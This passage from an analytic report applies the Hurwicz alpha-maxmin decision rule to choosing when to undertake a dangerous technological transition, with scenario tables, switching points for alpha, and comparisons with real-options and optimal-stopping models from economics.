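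The example also shows that convexity separates the Hurwicz rule from maxmin. In another theorem of Milnor's, which Maskin restates, convexity replaces linearity. It requires an even mixture of two optimal options to be optimal too when it is available. With Doom in the set, the coin toss violates convexity at every alpha below 1, so a planner who accepts convexity along with the other conditions must set alpha to 1, which makes the options tie again.

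### When the worst cases are almost equal

If the doom scenario is only nearly hopeless, alpha does not drop out completely. Suppose all the worst-case scores lie between 0 and some small number δ. Let T′ be the date with the highest best-case score and T″ the date that the Hurwicz rule picks. Since T″ scores at least as high as T′,

α·m(T″) + (1 − α)·M(T″) ≥ α·m(T′) + (1 − α)·M(T′).

Rearranging gives

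M(T′) − M(T″) ≤ α/(1 − α) · [m(T″) − m(T′)] ≤ αδ/(1 − α).

The chosen date's best-case score is therefore within αδ/(1 − α) of the highest available. With α = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

This limits how much of the best case the planner can give up, but it doesn't always determine the date. The best-case scores of the five dates differ by only 6 points, so a limit of 9 excludes none of them. For the limit to guarantee year 10 at α = 0.9, the worst-case scores would have to be within about 0.03 points of each other. At α = 0.5 the limit is δ, so differences of up to about a quarter of a point are small enough. As alpha approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, so an extremely cautious planner can still respond to tiny differences in the worst case, and only an exact tie makes alpha irrelevant at every value below 1.

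The previous section's cap on the probability of Doom produces near-ties of this kind. If no prior may give Doom more than 1 − ε, the lowest expected success chance is ε·L(T), where L(T) is the lowest success chance outside Doom. The highest is still M(T), because a prior may put all its weight on Easy. The score is αε·L(T) + (1 − α)·M(T). The table shows this score in percentage points for α = 0.9.

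| Highest probability allowed for Doom | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.05 | 15.63 | 18.35 | 19.30 | 13.75 | year 40 |
| 90% | 10.70 | 12.15 | 13.21 | 13.48 | 11.04 | year 40 |
| 99% | 9.89 | 10.06 | 10.12 | 9.99 | 9.41 | year 20 |
| 99.9% | 9.81 | 9.85 | 9.81 | 9.64 | 9.25 | year 10 |
| 100% | 9.80 | 9.83 | 9.78 | 9.60 | 9.23 | year 10 |

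Under maxmin, any cap below 100 percent on the probability of Doom restored year 40 as the transition date. Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.9, the cap must be below about 96 percent to keep that date. The higher the cap, the earlier the transition the rule recommends.

### How the most favourable scenario decides

When every date has the same worst case, the recommended date depends only on the most optimistic scenario, Easy. If optimists put the initial transition risk at 0.9 percent instead of 2 percent, the rule recommends an immediate transition. If they keep it at 2 percent but think the background hazard is ten times lower, it recommends waiting 30 years. Disagreements among pessimists and moderates about Slow progress and Dangerous waiting have no effect, as long as Easy remains the best scenario at every date.

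Optimists may also consider scenarios in which one of the two risks is absent. With no transition risk, the success chance is e^(−λT), which is 100 percent now and falls with every year of waiting. With no background hazard, it is 1 − q·e^(−ρT), which rises toward 100 percent but never reaches it. The table shows the best-case scores after adding such scenarios to the original three and Doom. Where a risk is present, it has the same values as in Easy.

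| Added scenario | Now | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Choice for α below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transition risk | 100% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 92.3% | now |
| No background hazard | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.96% | 99.999% | year 80 |
| Both of these, as separate scenarios | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.96% | 99.999% | now |
| Neither risk | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | tie |

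In the second row, year 80 ranks first only because it is the last date listed. Waiting longer always improves the best case, so if the planner can choose any date, no date is optimal. A society that kept following this advice would never make the transition and so, in the model, would never succeed.

The third row combines the two optimistic views. An immediate transition is best, but a very late one scores arbitrarily close to it. The lowest best-case score is in between, at about eight and a half years, which is close to the date the rule selected when Easy was the most favourable scenario. With two groups of extreme optimists in the set, the Hurwicz rule ranks the dates that suit one group or the other perfectly above any compromise.

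A tiny difference between best-case scores can decide the recommendation, just as a tiny difference between worst-case scores can. Suppose the most favourable scenario has no transition risk and a background hazard of 0.001 percent a year. Waiting 40 years then lowers the best-case score by only 0.04 points, but with Doom in the set the rule still recommends an immediate transition at every alpha below 1. In Slow progress, an immediate transition has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 55 percent for a transition in year 40.

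In the last row, the most favourable scenario has no background hazard and no transition risk, so M(T) is 100 percent at every date. With Doom also in the set, every date scores 1 − α, and the Hurwicz rule cannot choose at any alpha, including zero. Leximin still picks year 40, because a scenario that gives every date the same result doesn't affect its ranking. Both scenarios are already in the set if the planner is ignorant enough to admit every value, from zero upward, of the background hazard, the transition risk and the rate of safety progress, so the double tie doesn't depend on adding unusual scenarios.

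## How alpha sets the delay when worst cases differ slightly

Alpha is irrelevant only if the worst-case scores tie exactly. If they differ at all, the Hurwicz rule weighs how a change of date affects the worst case against how it affects the best case, and alpha sets the weights. At α = 0.5, a one-point gain in the chance of success in the worst case offsets a one-point loss in the best case, while at α = 0.9 it offsets a nine-point loss.

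### Why a higher alpha never lowers the worst-case score

Take two planners who face the same scenarios. One has an alpha of α₁ and picks date T₁. The other is more cautious, with a higher alpha of α₂, and picks T₂. Write Δm for m(T₂) − m(T₁) and ΔM for M(T₂) − M(T₁), the changes in the two scores from the first planner's date to the second's. Each planner's own date scores at least as high as the other's, so

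α₁·Δm + (1 − α₁)·ΔM ≤ 0,

α₂·Δm + (1 − α₂)·ΔM ≥ 0.

Reversing the signs in the first line and adding it to the second gives

(α₂ − α₁)·(Δm − ΔM) ≥ 0.

Since α₂ is larger than α₁, Δm is at least as large as ΔM. By the second line, a weighted average of the two changes is not negative, so the larger change, Δm, cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the first line implies that the smaller change, ΔM, cannot be positive. Raising alpha therefore never lowers the chosen date's worst-case score or raises its best-case score.

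The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the success curves or on how the planners break ties. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, prove a related result about weighted sums of two objectives. They show that, on each objective, the best solution under an intermediate weight lies between the best solutions under the two outer weights. They also show that this can fail with three or more objectives, so a planner who gave separate weights to the worst, middle and best scenarios could not rely on it.

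### Later or earlier

The proof is about scores rather than dates, and a higher alpha can postpone the transition or bring it forward, depending on which dates do better in the worst case. *Incentive Design for Efficient Building Quality of Service* (2012), a paper on incentives in running buildings, proves a theorem that covers the simplest cases. In the theorem, x is chosen to maximize λ·f(x) plus a second term, where λ is a weight, not the background hazard. A larger weight never leads to a smaller x if f always rises with x, and never leads to a larger x if f always falls.

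Dividing the Hurwicz score by 1 − α puts it in this form, with a weight of α/(1 − α) on m(T). If the set includes *Doom, slightly better late*, the worst-case score rises from each of the five dates to the next, so more caution can only lengthen the wait. The worst-case score falls from each date to the next if the set instead includes *Doom, slightly better early*, and more caution can then only shorten the wait.

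It is also unclear which choice is more cautious when developers can pause partway. Gan compares an early pause in AI development with a later one of the same length and with the same share of resources spent on safety. The early pause protects against more of the hazards along the way. During the later pause, stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn has less time to become outdated. Gan derives an exact condition for which pause removes more risk, but it depends on how productive research is over time, which the planner doesn't know.

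### Finding the switching points

Suppose that moving from one date to another raises the worst-case score by g points and lowers the best-case score by l points. The two dates have the same Hurwicz score when α·g = (1 − α)·l, so the planner switches at

α = l/(g + l).

In the original three scenarios without Doom, delaying from year 20 to year 40 raises the worst-case score by 4.99 points, from 38.12 to 43.11 percent, and lowers the best-case score by 1.71 points, from 97.75 to 96.04 percent. The rule therefore prefers year 40 to year 20 when alpha, the weight on the worst case, exceeds 1.71/(4.99 + 1.71), or about 0.26. The threshold between years 10 and 20 is 0.04, because the later date adds 12.3 points to the worst case and takes only half a point from the best. The rule never chooses an immediate transition, because year 10 is better on both scores. It never chooses year 80 either,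 because year 40 is better on both.

The table gives the switching points for the sets of scenarios used so far. At α = 0, the rule picks year 10 in every row.

| Added to the three original scenarios | Switches as alpha rises |
|---|---|
| Nothing | year 20 at 0.04, year 40 at 0.26 |
| Doom, slightly better late | year 20 at 0.53, year 40 at 0.66, year 80 at 0.71 |
| The same, with research ten times slower | year 20 at 0.92, year 40 at 0.95, year 80 at 0.96 |
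| Doom, slightly better early | now at 0.41 |
| Both variants of Doom | none |
| Exact Doom | none below 1 |

With the late variant, moving from year 40 to year 80 raises the worst case by 1.51 points and lowers the best case by 3.73, so the rule favors year 80 once alpha exceeds 3.73/5.24, or 0.71. The 23 points lost in Dangerous waiting don't enter the calculation, because that scenario is neither the worst nor the best at either date. Planners with alphas of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 seem to differ little in temperament, but under the rule they would wait 20, 40 and 80 years respectively.

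The third row shows an advantage of the Hurwicz rule over maxmin. When research in the doom scenario becomes ten times slower, the differences between the worst-case scores shrink by about the same factor. Maxmin still selects the date with the best worst-case score, however small the differences are. Under the Hurwicz rule, they affect the choice only if alpha is above 0.92, and this limit approaches 1 as they shrink further. The weight on the best case gives the planner some protection against letting tiny differences in a nearly hopeless scenario decide the date, but only because the planner chooses the date that suits Easy instead.

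When both variants are in the set, year 10 scores highest in the worst case and in the best case, so planners with different alphas agree on it. Their agreement is not evidence that year 10 is a good choice. The chance of success in Slow progress is still only 26 percent in that year.

### Alpha combined with a cap on Doom

Under a cap of 1 − ε on the probability of exact Doom, each date scores αε·L(T) + (1 − α)·M(T), with L(T) again its lowest success chance outside Doom. The cap multiplies every gain in the worst case by ε and leaves the losses in the best case unchanged. At the switch between two dates,

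α/(1 − α) = (1/ε) · l/g,

where l and g are the loss and gain without Doom. For years 20 and 40, l/g is 1.71/4.99, or 0.343. With ε at 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.43 and the switch comes at 3.43/4.43, or 0.77.

| Highest probability allowed for Doom | ε | Year 20 from | Year 40 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
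| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

Unlike under maxmin, the size of the cap on Doom's probability matters. Raising the cap from 90 to 99 percent raises the alpha at which the choice switches to year 40 from 0.77 to 0.97.

Alpha and the cap affect the date only through the quantity αε/(1 − α). A planner with an alpha of 0.5 who caps Doom at 90 percent therefore chooses the same date as one with an alpha of 0.91 who caps it at 99 percent. Both pick year 20 from the list, and they would still agree if they could choose any date. An observer who saw only the choice couldn't tell whether the planner was moderately cautious with the lower cap or very cautious with the higher one.

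The cap has a different effect if doom is only nearly certain. When the late variant can have a probability of at most 90 percent, the rule switches to year 20 at an alpha of 0.24 and to year 40 at 0.57. Both switches come at a lower alpha than with the same cap on exact Doom, because waiting helps slightly even in the doom scenario. The rule no longer switches to year 80, because the success chance under the worst admissible prior is 6.0 percent in year 40 and 5.0 percent in year 80. The chance falls because that prior gives the remaining 10 percent of the probability to Dangerous waiting.

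### The same alpha, five different dates

A planner with an alpha of 0.75 could end up with any date on the list.

| Set of scenarios or priors | Choice at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| With Doom, slightly better early | now |
| With exact Doom, capped at 99% | year 10 |
| With exact Doom, capped at 90% | year 20 |
| Without Doom | year 40 |
| With Doom, slightly better late | year 80 |

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), which applies alpha-maxmin to a central planner's choices, contrasts the rule with two other well-known models of decisions without firm probabilities. The smooth ambiguity model needs a probability distribution over the set, and the variational model needs a penalty function on it. Alpha-maxmin needs only the set, which makes it attractive to a planner who has no basis for choosing a distribution or penalty function. But because nothing reduces the influence of far-fetched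 members of the set, adding or removing one can change either score directly.

An alpha taken from one problem therefore can't be applied to another as a fixed measure of caution. Two agencies might both use an alpha of 0.75 and recommend dates 40 years apart because one excludes Doom from its scenarios and the other includes the late variant. They would need to compare their lists of scenarios before arguing about which agency is more cautious.

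### When the planner can choose any date

With only five dates to choose from, every change is a jump of at least ten years. If the planner can choose any date, the best one often satisfies

α·m′(T) + (1 − α)·M′(T) = 0,

where m′ and M′ are the changes in the two scores from waiting slightly longer, per year. One score must be rising and the other falling, at rates that cancel out after weighting. At year 20 in the original set, one more year adds 1.08 points to the worst case and costs 0.07 in the best. These balance at an alpha of about 0.06, so year 20 is the best date for a planner with that alpha.

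The condition applies only where both scores have a well-defined slope. The worst-case score in the original set has a kink at year 32, where Dangerous waiting replaces Slow progress as the worst scenario. Waiting raises this score by about 0.8 points a year just before that date and lowers it by about the same amount just after. Every planner with an alpha above 0.10 therefore stops waiting at year 32.

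| Alpha | Without Doom | With Doom, slightly better late | With Doom, slightly better early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| 0.05 | 17 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| 0.25 | 32 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 32 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| 0.7 | 32 years | 47 years | now |
| 0.75 | 32 years | 106 years | now |
| 0.8 | 32 years | 147 years | now |
| 1 | 32 years | 147 years | now |

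Without Doom, anyone who gives the worst case more than a tenth of the weight gets the same answer. With the late variant, the date hardly changes until alpha reaches 0.5, and raising alpha from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 100 years. Every date in between is best at some alpha, but nobody can state alpha precisely enough for this to differ in practice from a jump.

The date is so sensitive to alpha because both curves are almost straight over that period. Each year of waiting loses about 0.09 points in Easy at both year 40 and year 80, while the yearly gain in the doom variant falls only from 0.042 to 0.034 points. The alpha needed to justify waiting longer therefore rises only from 0.69 at year 40 to 0.73 at year 80. If the gains from waiting fell faster, the date would respond less to alpha.

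### Why the date can jump by decades

Geoffrion (1965), in *A Parametric Programming Solution To The Vector Maximum Problem*, studied how the best decision changes as the weight moves from one objective to another. If both objectives are strictly concave (their graphs curve downward everywhere) and some technical conditions hold, there is exactly one best decision for each weight, and it changes without jumps. The worst-case and best-case scores need not be concave. Each combines pieces of several success curves, and their weighted sum can have two peaks far apart. As alpha rises, one peak sinks relative to the other, and the recommendation jumps when the other peak becomes higher. The condition on the slopes can hold at both peaks and at a low point between them, so the planner also has to compare the scores.

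For example, the original three scenarios can be combined with the one based on Yudkowsky and Soares, in which every transition fails for the first 30 years. The worst-case score is then zero until year 30 and climbs steeply to 37 percent in year 48. After that it falls, because Dangerous waiting becomes the worst scenario. The best-case score still comes from Easy and peaks in year 7.

| Date | Worst-case score | Best-case score | Hurwicz score at α = 0.074 |
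|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0% | 98.3% | 91.0 |
| 30 years | 0% | 96.9% | 89.8 |
| 48 years | 37% | 95.3% | 91.0 |

The rule recommends year 7 when alpha is below about 0.074 and year 48 when it is above. Waiting a few years past year 7 makes the best case worse without improving the worst case, so a planner who waits beyond year 7 should wait until well after year 30.

No value of alpha makes the rule choose a date between years 7 and 48, although some of those dates are reasonable compromises. Year 38 has a worst-case score of 20 percent and a best-case score of 96.2 percent. No other date is better on both, but one of the two peaks always has a higher weighted sum. Raimundo and colleagues note that weighted sums in general have this limitation. When the set of attainable results is not convex, some undominated options never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

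A planner can also find such dates by maximizing one objective while requiring the other to reach a minimum level. Geoffrion shows that every undominated option solves a problem of this kind for some minimum, and the proof doesn't require concavity. A planner who insisted on at least a 20 percent chance of success in the worst case, and otherwise wanted the best result in Easy, would choose year 38. The planner then has to defend a minimum instead of a weight, but a 20 percent chance of survival may be easier to explain than an alpha of 0.07.

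Jumps can also come from the best-case score. Suppose we add a scenario called *Quiet world* to the original three, with a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year and a transition risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. An early transition is best if Easy is true, but a late one is best if Quiet world is true. The best-case score therefore has two peaks, 98.3 percent in year 7 and 98.7 percent in year 110, with a low of 95.2 percent in year 49.

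When alpha is 0, the rule picks year 110. As alpha rises to 0.03, the date gradually moves earlier to year 98 and then jumps to year 12. The date then moves later, reaching year 32 at an alpha of 0.10. More caution first makes the transition almost a century earlier and then postpones it by 20 years. The general rule still holds throughout; at the jump, for example, the worst-case score rises from 14 to 29 percent and the best-case score falls from 98.7 to 98.2 percent.

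### How to report the result

Because the date depends so heavily on alpha, an analyst should report it as a function of alpha, with the switching points, rather than as a single number. Geoffrion reported results this way for an imaginary firm that had to choose how much of four products to make before it knew their prices. The objectives were expected profit and, more cautiously, the profit the firm would exceed with 95 percent probability. A graph showed the best output of each product at every weight on the cautious objective, with marks at 0.60, 0.78 and 0.83, where the set of resource limits constraining the firm changed. Output changed continuously through these points, whereas the date in the timing problem jumps at its switching points.

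A second graph plotted the two kinds of profit against each other. At a weight of 0.807, for instance, the firm could expect a profit of $79,100 and had a 95 percent chance of making at least $32,700. Geoffrion intended the managers to choose a point on this curve by looking at the profits, so they did not have to decide which weight was right. The following table allows the same approach to the timing problem, for the original three scenarios with the late variant of Doom.

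| Date | Range of alpha | Doom, slightly better late (worst) | Easy (best) | Slow progress | Dangerous waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 to 0.53 | 0.5% | 98.3% | 25.8% | 67.0% |
| 20 years | 0.53 to 0.66 | 1.0% | 97.8% | 38.1% | 59.6% |
| 40 years | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.8% | 96.0% | 55.0% | 43.1% |
| 80 years | 0.71 to 1 | 3.3% | 92.3% | 69.7% | 20.1% |

The rule does not use the last two columns, but they show how much the choice of year can matter. At an alpha of 0.71, years 40 and 80 have the same Hurwicz score, but their chances of success differ by 15 percentage points in Slow progress and by 23 in Dangerous waiting. A planner who sees those differences may prefer one year even though the rule ranks them equally.

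People may be unable to state their alpha precisely, and Hope, Kosheleva and Kreinovich point out in *What If We Only Know Hurwicz's Optimism-Pessimism Parameter with Interval Uncertainty?* that it can also differ from person to person. They ask how to choose when we know only a range for it. One answer is to list every option that is best for some alpha in the range. For a committee whose members have alphas between 0.5 and 0.7, those options in the table are years 10, 20 and 40. Without Doom, the members would all choose year 40, so they could discuss whether the doom scenario belongs in the set instead of arguing about alpha.

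When a compromise wins over a wide range of weights, the choice doesn't depend much on the exact weight. In another of Geoffrion's examples, one option has an average payoff of 50 and a minimum of 10, another has an average of 48 and a minimum of 30, and a third has a payoff of 31 in every case. Geoffrion favours the second option because it comes close to the best on both measures. If the options are ranked by a weighted average of the two measures, it wins whenever the minimum has a weight between about 9 and 94 percent. By contrast, year 40 wins for only a twentieth of the possible alphas when the late variant is in the set.

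But the width of a range depends partly on which other dates are in the table, and it is not the probability that the date is right. If the planner removed year 80, the range for year 40 would extend from 0.66 to 1, although nothing about year 40 had changed.

The report should also vary the set of scenarios. Bostrom adds to the delay tables a contour map, where each line joins combinations of starting risk and safety progress that have the same optimal delay. A similar map could plot alpha against the cap on Doom, with lines where the recommended date changes. Readers could then see how far their own position is from the nearest line. For example, at an alpha of 0.75 and a cap of 90 percent, the recommendation is year 20, but raising alpha to 0.78 would change it to year 40.

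*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a developer must divide computing power between research, safety and customers before learning how productive safety work will be. For each budget, a table lists the shares for research and safety, the worst regret over the possible technologies, and the longest delay in months. Adding a worst-regret column to the table of dates would show each date's largest shortfall from the best available date, a measure of possible loss that doesn't depend on alpha. Of the four dates, year 40 has the smallest worst regret, 24 points in Dangerous waiting. The worst regret is 32 points for year 20 and 44 for year 10, both in Slow progress, and 47 for year 80 in Dangerous waiting.

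## Alpha-maxmin in models of when to invest or stop

So far the planner has fixed a date in advance. Economists more often study a decision maker who watches conditions change and acts once they are good enough. For example, a firm may consider investing in a project whose profits vary randomly and whose cost it can't recover if profits later collapse. Economists call the right to postpone the investment the *option to wait*. This option is valuable because a firm that waits can still decline if the news is bad. The best policy is usually to invest the first time profits reach a certain threshold.

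Schröder (2011), in *Investment under Ambiguity with the Best and Worst in Mind*, gives the example of a project that costs 10. Its profits grow by 5 percent a year on average, with random swings of about 20 percent, and the firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year. If the firm must invest now or never, it should invest if yearly profits are at least 0.50, but if it can delay, it should wait until they reach 1.32.

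### How a little optimism changes an investment

Schröder asks what happens if the firm doesn't know the average growth rate. It knows only that the rate lies between g₁ and g₂ and has no probabilities for the values in between, a situation that economists call *ambiguity*. Profits that start at π a year and grow at rate g are worth π/(r − g), where r is now the discount rate. With alpha as the weight on the worst case (Schröder puts it on the best), the project is worth

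V = π · [α/(r − g₁) + (1 − α)/(r − g₂)].

The table shows the lowest yearly profits at which a firm that must invest now or never would go ahead.

| Possible growth rates | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3% to 7% | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1% to 9% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2% to 9.8% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

More pessimistic firms always require higher profits before investing. But more ambiguity can make even a rather pessimistic firm more willing to invest. At α = 0.9, a range of 3 to 7 percent raises the required profits, a range of 1 to 9 percent brings them back to their original level, and the widest range cuts them by two thirds. The project's value can't fall below zero in the worst case, but in the best case it grows without limit as g₂ approaches the discount rate. Schröder proves that, at any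 α below 1, more ambiguity raises the project's value once the range is wide enough.

The effect of pessimism can reverse if turning the project down is ambiguous too. Suppose abandoning it could bring an average gain or loss of up to 10. A pure pessimist expects to lose 10 by abandoning it, as much as the project costs, and so invests even if profits are zero. With growth of 3 to 7 percent, a pure optimist would demand profits of 0.60. A society considering whether to postpone or refuse a dangerous technology is in a similar position, because it doesn't know the background hazard.

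When the firm has an option to wait, Schröder could solve the model only for pure optimists and pure pessimists. With growth rates of 1 to 9 percent, the optimist invests when profits reach 1.22 and the pessimist when they reach 1.50. The usual method of working backward from later decisions fails for values of alpha between these extremes because the firm may later abandon its own plan. *Real Options, Ambiguity, and Dynamic Consistency* (Schröder, 2020) points out that most other investment models with ambiguity have the same difficulty.

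### Stopping early to escape ambiguity

Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, solved a related problem for every alpha. An agent may sell an asset once, at any time, for a fixed price K. If the asset's market value is X at that moment, the agent gains K − X, or nothing if X is above K. The market value moves at random, and the agent knows only that its volatility, the size of the random swings, lies between σ₁ and σ₂. If the agent sells at time τ, the objective is

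α · (lowest expected value of e^(−rτ)·(K − X)) + (1 − α) · (highest expected value of the same gain),

where the lowest and highest values are taken over the possible volatilities. Low volatility is the worst case for an agent who waits, because X is then less likely to fall far below K.

Huang and Yu look for equilibrium policies, which the agent would have no reason to abandon at any later moment. If average growth isn't negative, it is enough to consider policies of the form "sell once X falls to a". At a market value x above a, the value of waiting is

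(K − a) · [α·(a/x)^(m₁) + (1 − α)·(a/x)^(m₂)].

In the simplest version, the asset's average growth equals the discount rate, and then m₁ = 2r/σ₁² and m₂ = 2r/σ₂². Write m for αm₁ + (1 − α)m₂. As x rises just above a, the value of waiting falls at the rate (K − a)·m/a, while the gain from selling immediately falls at the rate 1. The agent will keep to the policy only if waiting loses value no faster than selling does, so a must be at least

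a* = K · m/(1 + m).

Every threshold from a* to K gives an equilibrium, and Huang and Yu show that a* is the best of them at every market value. Since m₁ is larger than m₂, a* rises with alpha. Suppose that K is 100, the discount rate is 5 percent and the volatility is between 20 and 40 percent. The agent sells when the market value falls to 38 if alpha is 0, to 61 if alpha is 0.5, and to 71 if alpha is 1. The most cautious agent therefore sells soonest and gains only 29, compared with 62 for the pure optimist. Huang and Yu attribute the early sale to a wish to leave the ambiguous environment.

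Their formula also covers an unknown discount rate. This makes it more relevant to a society facing an unknown background hazard, because a constant hazard shrinks the expected payoff over time just as a discount rate does. Suppose the asset has no average growth, the volatility is 30 percent, and the discount rate is somewhere between 2 and 10 percent. The selling threshold then rises from 25 at α = 0 to 52 at α = 1, so an agent who fears a high hazard acts sooner.

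A best equilibrium doesn't always exist. In another of Huang and Yu's examples, the agent receives the market value itself on selling, and that value grows faster than the discount rate. A higher selling threshold is always better, but an agent who never sells gains nothing. The same thing happened in the timing problem when the most favourable scenario had no background hazard.

*Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) also uses equilibrium policies for an agent with alpha-maxmin preferences. The agent trades continuously instead of choosing when to take a single step, so the model has no counterpart to the transition date.

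### Where the ambiguity lies

Pessimists sell early in Huang and Yu's model but invest late in Schröder's model with an option to wait. The results differ because the agents know different things about the payoff from acting. Alvarez and Christensen (2019), in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, give a general argument for agents who apply maxmin. If the payoff from acting now is known, ambiguity can only lower the value of waiting. Whenever waiting is worthwhile in the worst case, it is also worthwhile without ambiguity, so an agent who faces ambiguity never waits longer than one who doesn't. The argument fails if the consequences of acting are ambiguous too.

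In *The Worst Case for Real Options*, Trojanowska and Kort (2010) study a firm that applies maxmin to a project with a limited life, whose growth rate remains ambiguous after the investment. Ambiguity makes the option to wait less valuable, which lowers the profit level at which the firm invests, but it also makes the project less valuable, which raises that level. The table uses the values in their illustrations: a cost of 100, a discount rate of 20 percent, volatility of 20 percent, and growth of 10 percent without ambiguity.

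| Lowest possible growth rate | Profits required for a 15-year project | Profits required for a project that lasts forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no ambiguity) | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| 4% | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| 0% | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| −10% | 35.1 | 34.7 |

Moderate ambiguity makes the firm accept lower profits for the 15-year project, but severe ambiguity makes it demand higher profits. For a permanent project, ambiguity always makes the firm demand higher profits. Even when the firm would accept lower profits, it may never invest. If profits start at 20 and growth may be as low as zero, the chance that they ever reach 28.8 is only 69 percent in the worst case. Without ambiguity, they are certain to reach the required level eventually. Trojanowska and Kort therefore conclude that ambiguity can bring investment forward in the short run while making it less likely in the long run. They also cite Miao and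 Wang, who found that ambiguity speeds up investment if investing resolves it, but may delay investment if it persists.

A dangerous transition can involve either kind of ambiguity. Suppose that in the report's model ρ is 10 percent and the planner can choose any date. In the first case, only the background hazard is unknown, and in the second, only the starting transition risk is.

| Unknown quantity | Known quantity | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
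|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, between 0.1% and 1% | q = 50% | 39 years | 23 years | 17 years |
| q, between 2% and 50% | λ = 0.1% | 7 years | 33 years | 39 years |

More caution brings the transition forward by 22 years in the first case and delays it by 32 years in the second. The first case resembles Huang and Yu's, because waiting is ambiguous but the risk of the transition at each date is known. In the second case, the transition itself is ambiguous. Both cases fit the rule that a higher alpha never lowers the chosen date's worst-case score.

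### When a rival can move too

Competition can change which scenario is the worst. *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor* (Hellmann and Thijssen, 2016) studies two firms that can invest in the same technology, at least one of which applies maxmin to an unknown growth rate. The firm that invests first earns more until its rival also invests. Low growth reduces the first firm's income, but high growth leads the rival to invest sooner. In the paper's numerical examples, the rival's investment cuts the first firm's income by 44 percent.

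Hellmann and Thijssen prove that if this loss is large enough, the worst case for the first firm changes as the market grows. It is the lowest possible growth rate when the market is small, and the highest when the market is close to the size at which the rival would enter. In their numerical examples, more ambiguity raises the profits at which the ambiguity-averse firm invests. The published version, Hellmann and Thijssen (2018), adds that ambiguity reduces the pressure to invest before the rival does and can increase a firm's value.

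Fast technical progress could similarly help or hurt a society planning a dangerous transition. It may help safety research, but it may also make it easier for someone else to launch the technology recklessly, which adds to the background hazard. Suppose q is 90 percent. With slow progress, λ is 0.1 percent and ρ is 2 percent, and with fast progress, λ is 2 percent and ρ is 10 percent. Slow progress is the worst case for any transition before about year 32, and fast progress is the worst case after that. A planner therefore can't tell which forecast is the pessimistic one without first specifying the transition date.

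### When a failure would end everything

Schröder's result that a little optimism can dominate the decision depends on profits having no upper limit. A chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so it limits how good the best case can be. But the effect returns if the planner counts years of life, as Bostrom does. With Easy and Doom in the set, an immediate launch gives about 1,370 expected years in the best case and none in the worst, while never launching gives 40 in both. If those are the only options, the Hurwicz rule recommends an immediate launch unless the planner is almost completely pessimistic, with an alpha of about 0.97 or more.

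Extreme scenarios also affect the decision differently if the agent has a safe way out. In Huang and Yu's model, an agent with an alpha of 0.1 sells at 45 if the volatility is between 20 and 40 percent. If the volatility could be as low as 2 percent, waiting is nearly hopeless in the worst case, and the same agent sells at 96. The worst case has a tenth of the weight but more than doubles the threshold, because selling still brings a guaranteed gain in that case. Exact Doom has no such effect, since neither waiting nor acting can succeed.

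A firm that invests at the wrong time loses money, but it usually survives and other firms can learn from the mistake, whereas a failed transition leaves nobody to learn from it. The firms in these models also observe their profits continually, but a society may have little advance evidence of whether a transition would succeed. If the society could reliably measure the remaining transition risk, a threshold for that risk would be more useful than a date fixed decades ahead.

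Braouezec and Joliet (2019), in *Valuing an investment project using no-arbitrage and the alpha-maxmin criteria*, come closer to the timing problem in one respect, because their firm faces at least three scenarios without probabilities. They value the option to wait by requiring that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading. Combined with alpha-maxmin, this requirement leads the firm to act as if it assigned positive probabilities to only three or four scenarios, however many it faces. No comparable market could price human survival, so a planner can't use the no-arbitrage part of the method.

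The firms in Schröder's model and in Trojanowska and Kort's see how profits develop, but this never narrows the range of possible growth rates, so they don't learn which scenario is true. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024) allows the agent to learn about the scenarios, but it replaces alpha-maxmin with the smooth ambiguity model. Applied to the timing problem, that model would rank dates by the sum over scenarios of p_s·v(W_s(T)), where p_s is the probability of scenario s and v is a curve expressing the planner's aversion to ambiguity. Exact Doom adds the same amount, its probability times v(0), to every date's sum, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The planner's caution still influences the choice through the other scenarios, which it doesn't under the Hurwicz rule.

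## Can any value of alpha be justified?

The investment models treat alpha as a given fact about the firm. A planner who picks a transition date for everyone has to defend their choice of alpha, and how they can do so depends on what alpha means. It might be a taste, like the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described. It might measure how good the evidence is, or express a moral view about how much caution we owe to the people at risk.

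### Taste, evidence and moral caution

If alpha is a taste, someone has to decide whose taste counts. The planner's dislike of uncertainty is a poor reason to change a date that affects everybody. The average alpha of the population seems fairer, but it leaves out future generations, who also have a stake in the outcome. An average can also select a date that nobody wants. Suppose the set includes *Doom, slightly better late*, and that half the population has an alpha of 0.4 and the other half 0.8. The first group favours year 10 and the second group favours year 80, but the average alpha of 0.6 selects year 20.

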